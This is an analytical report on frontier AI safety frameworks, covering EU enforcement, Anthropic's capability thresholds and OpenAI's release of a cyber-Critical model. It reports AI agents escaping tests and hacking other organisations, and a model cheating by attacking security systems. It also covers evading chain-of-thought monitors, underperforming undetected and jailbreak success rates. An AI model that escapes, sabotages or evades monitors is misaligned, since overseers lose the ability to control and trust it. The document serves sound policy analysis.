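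A change like that would still be hard to defend. The AI Office would have the old threshold, the new one and the company's explanation for the change, and it can demand further documents. California's law also requires a company to publish and justify a material change, but beyond that it relies mostly on the risk of embarrassment to restrain companies. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI clarified an ambiguous threshold on release day, might have turned out differently if a regulator had questioned the wording months earlier.

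The reply is fairly convincing about companies changing their thresholds, but it doesn't answer the complaint that some thresholds are wrong from the start. A company that expects to follow its framework strictly has a reason to make it lax when first writing it. Keeping its threshold at 60% did not make our hypothetical competitor's model any safer.

The best available check is for the AI Office to compare signatories' frameworks, all of which it receives unredacted. If four companies used 20% and one used 60%, the Office could ask the fifth to justify the difference. This would catch an outlier, but not an industry that tolerates too much risk as a whole. The Code makes that problem slightly worse by defining "best practice" as what developers of these models accept as best. It often requires the "state of the art", which is meant to go further, but that standard is better suited to methods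 than to deciding how many deaths or how much damage to tolerate.

The case for letting companies choose their own thresholds for now is reasonable. Officials in 2025 could not have picked a success rate on a hacking test that would still make sense two years later, and a bad official number would have protected every company that met it. These reasons count against fixing capability thresholds in law, but much less against limiting the final risk, because the public's tolerance for harm such as a poisoned water supply does not change with each new model.

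### Signatories and the Commission's powers

Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic has also signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter in 2025, and Meta refused to sign.

Meta refused to sign the Code but must still comply with the AI Act. Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that the company must show in some other way that it has assessed and reduced systemic risk, and can expect more requests for information than signatories get. Every developer has until August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

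The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. California, by comparison, can seek at most $1 million per violation.

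These powers come closer to New York's abandoned ban than anything now in force in the American states, but they work best after a release. Developers must notify the Commission about a frontier model, so the AI Office knows it is coming, but a signatory's full report, including its reasons for calling the risks acceptable, is not due until the day of release. A company acting in good faith can submit a shorter version then and send the rest up to 15 working days later. That may be soon enough for a closed model, but a recall order would do little once the weights were public.

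The Code gives officials earlier warning of incidents than SB 53 does. If a gang stole Tern's weights but had not hurt anyone, SB 53 would not require a report. A signatory to the Code would have to tell the AI Office within five days of learning of the theft. The deadline would be two days if Tern had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

The European Commission says it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", informal discussions of how a company assesses its risks, and to use its formal powers when those aren't enough. But it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after those powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE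 réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the requests went to dozens of companies.

In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after agents at both companies had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. In early December it was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), though it was reportedly preparing formal investigations. One difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. The Code does cover development and a company's own use of a model, so a signatory may have promised more than the law requires.

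The rules issued since the Code mostly concern procedure. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 covers how companies must give the Commission access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts and how a company can respond before any fine (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and a panel of 60 independent scientists now supports its enforcement work, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

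The AI Office will need that help. The Code's drafters recommended 100 people for its AI safety unit alone, and Christoph described the unit as small in May 2026. Companies have chosen their own risk tiers and written their own justifications, so the Office can enforce Commitment 4 only if its staff know enough to tell a company that its threshold for acceptable risk is wrong.

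## Anthropic's capability thresholds, from Claude Opus 4 to the 2026 policy

Anthropic set danger levels for its own models well before the EU asked companies to. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, it promised to add safeguards once a model reached defined levels of ability, and not to train or release the model without those safeguards. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards than any earlier model, because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to hold back even if its competitors did not.

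### The decision on Claude Opus 4

The version in force at the time, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), paired capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Earlier models ran under ASL-2, which included training a model to refuse harmful requests and enough security to stop most opportunistic thieves. A model needed ASL-3 once it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background was an undergraduate STEM degree.

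ASL-3 requires safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security that keeps criminals and other non-government attackers from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic met the misuse requirement largely with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material.

The policy also had a rule for inconclusive tests, the kind of rule Tern's developer needed in the first section. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

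Anthropic tested Opus 4 with virology questions, longer biology tasks and probing by outside experts. The most informative test was an uplift trial. According to the system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had eight to ten people. The comparison group could use only the internet, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders scored the plans for accuracy and completeness.

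| Group | Average score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 points | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 points | 1.7 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 points | 2.5 times |

Anthropic had tentatively estimated that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was therefore within the acceptable range, but Anthropic thought it too close to the limit to be sure and released it under ASL-3 on 22 May. Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, stayed under ASL-2.

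That caution was justified, because the trial was far too small to distinguish 2.5 from 2.8. If the comparison group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4 would have exceeded the threshold. If the two averages were at opposite ends of their margins of error, the uplift could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 6.3 times. Halving those margins would take about four times as many participants.

A ratio was also awkward to use because its maximum depended on the comparison group's score. That group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from the Opus 4 group would have been only a fourfold uplift, and no model could have reached the upper line of 5. If the participants had been skilled enough to score 50% with the internet alone, no model could have passed 2. A company that wanted a reassuring result could therefore get one by recruiting more skilled participants.

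Anthropic was less strict about security. Version 2.2, which took effect eight days before the release, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than a theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out. That is plausible for weapons misuse, but the company narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it, and the EU's AI Office would now want that kind of late change explained.

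### From a test score to real harm

A trial like this comes closer to measuring marginal risk than a written exam does, because it compares people who have the model with people who don't. But an attacker with a good plan still has to get materials, do the laboratory work and avoid the police.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year want to make such a weapon and one in 100 can write a workable plan. If one in 50 of those people completes the remaining steps, someone succeeds every five years on average. A model that multiplies the number of workable plans by 2.5 shortens that to every two years. But if the laboratory work is so hard that only one in 5,000 completes it, the same model shortens the average wait from 500 years to 200. The trial result would be the same in both cases, but the model would add a hundred times more expected harm in the first.

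The average score may not track the number of workable plans. If a plan has to be 90% right to be any use, the best participant's score matters more than the average. A determined group would have months instead of two days, so it might reach 63% without AI, or get much more out of the model than the volunteers did. The model could also help in the laboratory, which a planning trial doesn't measure.

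Anthropic has tried to fill this gap by supporting a large trial of laboratory work. But in a post on the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the results of such research remained ambiguous and that more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. According to its report on a later model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic also ran two uplift trials for that model, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. An uplift trial of this size can give a company good reason to add safeguards, but not to leave them off.

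### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

The rewritten policy, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. One of Anthropic's three reasons for the change was the ambiguity it had faced with Opus 4. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would alert governments and competitors, but its statement that it couldn't rule out a crossing had alerted hardly anyone.

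Anthropic also blamed politics, saying that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth and that talk of safety had made little progress at the US federal level. Finally, the next safeguards looked too hard for one company to achieve alone. The research institute RAND describes five levels of security for model weights, and judged the fifth, which would stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

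The timing makes a less flattering explanation possible, which is that Anthropic dropped a threshold because it was becoming hard to show that its models had not crossed it. The rewrite removed the old policy's threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like.

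Anthropic gained little by this, however. Crossing the old threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which the company already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. It published a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the same day anyway, and the new policy also has a threshold for that danger. Dropping the requirements for more advanced models was a much bigger concession.

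### The four thresholds in version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic's policy page. For each threshold, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
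|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and brief policymakers on the worst threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with RAND's fourth level of security |
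| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the models won't carry out sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
| Automated research | Complete ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, audit the models and publish the findings | Make a strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

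The threshold for known weapons keeps the 2025 wording about people with an undergraduate degree, but it no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and the weapon must now have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic says it expects to meet the industry standard here continuously but can't guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

A novel weapon is one whose consequences could be comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, which has killed more than seven million people by official counts. A model crosses this threshold if it can stand in for one of the few specialists, perhaps hundreds in the world, whom a team would have to recruit if it had only the best AI models of 2023. The hypothetical team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from the best international programmes. Anthropic deserves credit for specifying a fixed baseline, which stops a series of small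 increases from adding up unnoticed.

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are good enough at acting alone and deceptively to make serious sabotage plausible. Anthropic thinks the threshold applies first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. A model could cross the threshold without becoming more capable if the company gave it more access.

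A model would cross the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as crossed if it observed or expected AI progress at double the normal pace, provided that automation was plausibly a large part of the cause and progress was likely to accelerate further. For example, if three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient normally improve AI ninefold in a year, double the pace would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year. The normal pace is both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

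None of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks. Version 2.2 listed hacking as a capability to watch but set no threshold for it, and version 3.4 doesn't list it. Tern's ability to break into networks would therefore not cross any of the four, even though Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 because of fears about hacking. Anthropic also assesses its models under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with laws such as SB 53.

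### "Catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning

Anthropic explains this division in a footnote to the policy. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Where a law such as SB 53 sets specific thresholds, Anthropic addresses them in separate compliance documents.

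A good reason to use the plain meaning of "catastrophic" is that a company organising its safety work around California's figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries could devote as much effort to a poisoning that kills 60 people as to an engineered pandemic. The plain meaning also avoids having to count harm separately for each incident, as California does.

If Anthropic calls catastrophic risk "very low", a reader who knows California's SB 53 could take that as a statement about attacks with more than 50 casualties. Strictly, the statement is about something far larger, and it could be true of a model that carried a considerable risk of an attack killing 60 people. The term "catastrophic damages" in the threshold for known weapons can be misread in the same way, because 60 deaths would count under SB 53's definition but would hardly be a destabilization of global systems.

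The footnote may also matter in court. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes to comply with the law. If that framework is the compliance document, breaking a promise found only in the Responsible Scaling Policy would probably not be a violation in itself, so that policy may be harder to enforce even though its goals are more ambitious. California could still act if Anthropic made false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

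### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It now says of its recommendations for the industry, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The 2025 policy required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states, for a model that dramatically accelerated AI development. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic plans to complete research projects on security, and protection against theft by states is only a recommendation for the whole industry. For advanced weapons capabilities, Anthropic had expected to require ASL-4 and now plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

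Anthropic correctly replies that the policy was always meant to change, but a promise is only useful if it holds when keeping it becomes a burden, and the company revised this one because it expected the next steps to be too burdensome. It did so openly and in advance, which is better than missing the standard and reinterpreting it afterwards.

Its main defence is a collective-action argument. The total danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused.

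We can test this with Tern's numbers. With safeguards that stop 36 of 40 criminal groups, Tern adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk. Suppose a competitor already sells an equally capable model that stops only 32. Most groups that can get past Tern's safeguards can probably get past the competitor's too, so withdrawing Tern might lower the risk by only 0.1 points. Suppose also that Tern's developer does safety research that would help the competitor stop 34 groups, but can't afford to continue it without sales. That research would have lowered the risk by 0.2 points, so withdrawing Tern would do more harm than good.

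But if no competitor has such a model, withdrawing Tern saves the full 0.4 points and the argument fails. It also fails if the research is worth less than the company thinks, and a company is a poor judge of how much the world needs its research. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to delay a model that crosses the automated-research threshold until it can make a strong safety case, but only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic promises to match their protections. If competitors are close and some are careless, it doesn't promise a delay, though it says it would strongly consider one. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it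 is in. Development can now continue when Anthropic is uncertain about competitors, whereas in 2025 it added safeguards when it was uncertain about a model.

Any developer can make the same argument about its competitors. To limit the use of this argument, Anthropic promises that when danger across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on a comparison with competitors, it will publish that comparison and what it has done to seek regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints directors, must approve. These checks are sensible, but they are all internal to the company.

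The retreat is also in tension with Anthropic's belief in a "race to the top", in which competitors copy good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then became much more interested in that practice. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. If competitors follow Anthropic's example this readily, they may copy the retreat as well.

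The collective-action argument is strongest for misuse of a capability that several companies already sell. It is much weaker for sabotage by Anthropic's own models on its computers. A competitor's carelessness doesn't make such sabotage less dangerous, so the company could have kept a firm promise to stop for that risk.

### The Risk Reports

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, is mostly about Opus 4.6. For each danger, it covers the threat model, the model's capabilities, the safeguards and the residual risk.

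For known biological and chemical weapons, the threat is a person or small group with limited resources. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had high levels of biological and chemical knowledge, so it kept the model under ASL-3. The safeguards include classifiers, vetting of users who are exempt from them, and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks. Anthropic rated the remaining risk "very low but not negligible". It gave sabotage the same rating, called the risk from automated research "very low", and called the risk from novel weapons low "but with substantial uncertainty".

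The assessments consider both how much Anthropic adds to the risk from other developers and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The second is a useful check on the collective-action argument, because a company can't address it by pointing to careless competitors. But Anthropic gives its ratings in words and attaches no probability to "very low".

The report then concludes that Anthropic's work passes a cost-benefit test for society because it keeps the company able to do several potentially beneficial things. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision, so two of the people with the most to gain from the company's existence judge whether it is worth the risk.

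METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated R&D was very low. The conclusion could still have been correct.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) applied the policy to Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2. Its argument about misalignment rests partly on the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that Anthropic would probably catch or contain most harmful behaviour. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

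The Next Web considered the disclosure in its headline more serious. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons were not running on contractors' chats. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous customers, so the added risk may have been small. But the February report, which came out during this period, had included those classifiers among the safeguards behind its rating.

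Judgements about novel weapons are getting harder. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons but not as crossing the threshold for novel ones, and said in its report on the model that this conclusion was much less clear than before. It reached the same conclusion about the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with the conclusion on the public evidence but objected that it depended far too heavily on the subjective judgements of a few experts.

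### Crossing the automated-research threshold

Anthropic has had even more trouble with the threshold for automated research. In April it clarified that doubling the pace of AI progress was different from doubling researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were keeping progress steady while other sources of progress slowed. The August report covers Anthropic's models up to 15 July, a week after that revision took effect.

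The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. The 0.03 difference between that figure and two is meaningless because acceleration is so hard to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

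On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Eight days earlier it had admitted to investors that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. Acting on expectations is therefore sensible, because by the time test results show faster progress, the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

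Crossing the threshold makes outside review, previously optional, compulsory for any Risk Report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the August report but hadn't. METR reviewed parts of it anyway, on varying terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though the company made no redactions. The policy's formal process gives reviewers more freedom, since Anthropic can stop them from revealing confidential information but not from criticising the company.

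Anthropic had already finished one of the tasks it set itself for this threshold, an automated system for finding jailbreaks. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic completed the system in October, ahead of the January 2027 target, and had compared it with the outside hackers it pays to look for jailbreaks.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. The pause is evidence that a leading developer can hold back models on its own, at least for a while, even though the collective-action argument had made this sound self-defeating. However, a pause on general release does not by itself limit Anthropic's internal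 use of new models, which is how AI would speed up AI research.

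## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the release of GPT-6 Astra

None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers hacking, but OpenAI's equivalent policy has two levels for it, High and Critical. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model called Astra was its first to reach Critical, and two days later it released Astra to the public. The policy allows the release of a Critical model if it has safeguards that OpenAI decides are good enough.

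### Severe harm and the five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy first published in December 2023. It covers "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with smaller harms. The threshold for economic damage is at least 200 times California's, and the threshold for casualties is 40 times California's if "thousands" means at least 2,000.

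The definition does not require the harm to come from a single incident, and economic damage is broader than California's loss of property. Losses from the frozen payments network in the California examples would count towards the total, including lost sales, but $3 billion is far below hundreds of billions.

OpenAI tracks a capability closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
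- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm at the end of the path is large enough to meet the definition.
- Net new: that kind of attacker could not do it, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly stop it once it has begun.

Tern, the invented model that can break into well-defended networks, easily meets the first two criteria. Severity is harder to establish, because a $1 billion attack on one water utility is far too small. Its developer would need a threat model in which criminals use Tern against hundreds of targets. Because the baseline is fixed at 2021, such an attack still counts as new whatever competitors' recent models can do, so a series of small increases in risk cannot remove hacking from the list.

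The last criterion excludes most slow harms. A long run of small thefts would probably not meet it, because OpenAI could detect the thefts and act before the losses became severe. In 2025 the company stopped tracking persuasion under the framework because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. Three tracked categories remained after it also made nuclear and radiological weapons a subject for further research, partly because nobody can study nuclear weapons development fully without classified information.

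### What High and Critical require

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process for a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
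| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI classes a capability as High if it significantly increases an existing risk, and as Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm with no ready precedent. Under these definitions, Tern would be High.

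OpenAI promises stronger security during development for models it rates High. If the danger is biological, chemical or cyber, it also promises to have safeguards against misuse in place before release. If a model is rated High for cyber ability and OpenAI uses it widely inside the company, OpenAI must also protect against the model's own misbehaviour. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about when this last requirement applies.

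Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI must also "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. No such standard existed in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

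### From 7 August to 3 September

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, from internal tests and experts' assessments. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI acted without waiting for proof. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. It also promised to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model's capabilities.

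OpenAI's delay of Astra may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5 from most customers over fears about hacking, but that restricted access to a finished model.

OpenAI was also dealing with a second problem, a July incident in which agents built on other OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response to both problems. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

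OpenAI had also built a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to staff, who have 30 minutes to show that an alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. This is a large share, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) overstates it by calling it "a fifth of the machine", because the figure does not cover all of OpenAI's computing.

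The large training run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and gave some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Its training data might have included those flaws, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws in the process. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and built working attacks from them.

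Results on real software are much better evidence than a written exam. But the Critical definition refers to "many" critical systems, or to new strategies for whole attacks, and the published examples cover only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI based its conclusion on the whole investigation, so these examples don't have to justify the rating on their own. If OpenAI was wrong, overrating the model's danger was a safer mistake than underrating it.

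The same announcement said that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

### How good the safeguards were

OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra acting without authorisation. To limit misuse, it restricted access to the strongest cyber functions. The standard version refuses advanced hacking tasks, including writing code that demonstrates an attack, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A small group of testers got fuller access first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

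OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks. On the company's cyber jailbreak tests, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

An attacker who keeps trying could still get past refusals alone. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, ten attempts would give a nearly 60% chance of at least one success. Other layers, such as classifiers and closer scrutiny of risky accounts, are supposed to catch the attacker before the tenth attempt. The overall risk depends on how often someone gets past all the layers together, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

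To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks, with a tempting opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The test was based on the Hugging Face breach. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

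OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. According to the same overview, Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. It could underperform without detection when testers instructed it to, and it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

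OpenAI stresses that it told the model to hide in most of these tests, and that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol overall. The finding still weakens the good results. A model may leave a trap alone because it respects the rules or because it has recognised the trap, and its written reasoning is now a less reliable way to tell which. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to check alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

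*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, had already objected to relying on behaviour in tests. A model disposed to evade its safeguards could behave well throughout testing and take a catastrophic action only rarely after release. The published results do not show that Astra is such a model, but a low rate of bad behaviour in tests cannot rule it out.

### Why a Critical model could be released

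A Critical rating describes what a model could do without safeguards. The release decision depends on the risk that remains with safeguards in place, as it did for Tern, whose developer had set a limit of half a percentage point. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but sets no numerical limit.

The April 2025 critique rightly objected that this phrase has almost no content, because it would apply equally well to what any dangerous model needs. If one engineer at OpenAI thought a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of severe harm was acceptable and another would accept only one in a million, the framework would give them no way to settle the disagreement, and they would have to ask the chief executive.

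The instruction to halt development is harder to reconcile with what OpenAI did. Read literally, it required OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until the company had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new controls and continued some smaller-scale training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the company to slow down, which is milder than the framework's wording.

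OpenAI has a reasonable defence. When it announced stricter controls on 7 August, it had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, and it had strengthened the controls further by the time it confirmed the rating. This fits the purpose of the halt, which was to prevent work on a dangerous model without protection, but it fits the text less well because OpenAI announced a list of controls rather than a standard that others could measure Astra against.

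### What outsiders could check

OpenAI said it believed the safeguards were sufficient. Its safety overview mentions external jailbreak testing but names no outside body that agreed. Under the framework, outsiders test a model's capabilities or safeguards only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testing is available. In the framework's first version, OpenAI had promised that independent third parties would audit its results. The April 2025 critique accuses OpenAI of ignoring that commitment.

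The public had two days between the Critical rating and the release, whereas the EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. Invited testers may have had longer, since OpenAI first raised the possibility in early August.

Once Astra was available, anyone could try to get past its refusals, and success would show that the safeguards were too weak. The people who maintain the affected software could confirm the two flaws that OpenAI was reporting to them. But ordinary customers could not repeat the tests behind the rating, because the tests required access that most users don't have. Outsiders who suspected that OpenAI had missed some other danger would therefore have had to take the company's word that it hadn't.

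On 16 November, the research organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce began assessing OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Such access could fill much of the gap for later models, but it began more than ten weeks after Astra's release.

### The promised rewrite

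In its 18 August announcement, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework so that it would cover training as well as deployment and better reflect what future models can do. It gave no date. Constantin noted that most of the framework dated from December 2023, although the version in force was from April 2025.

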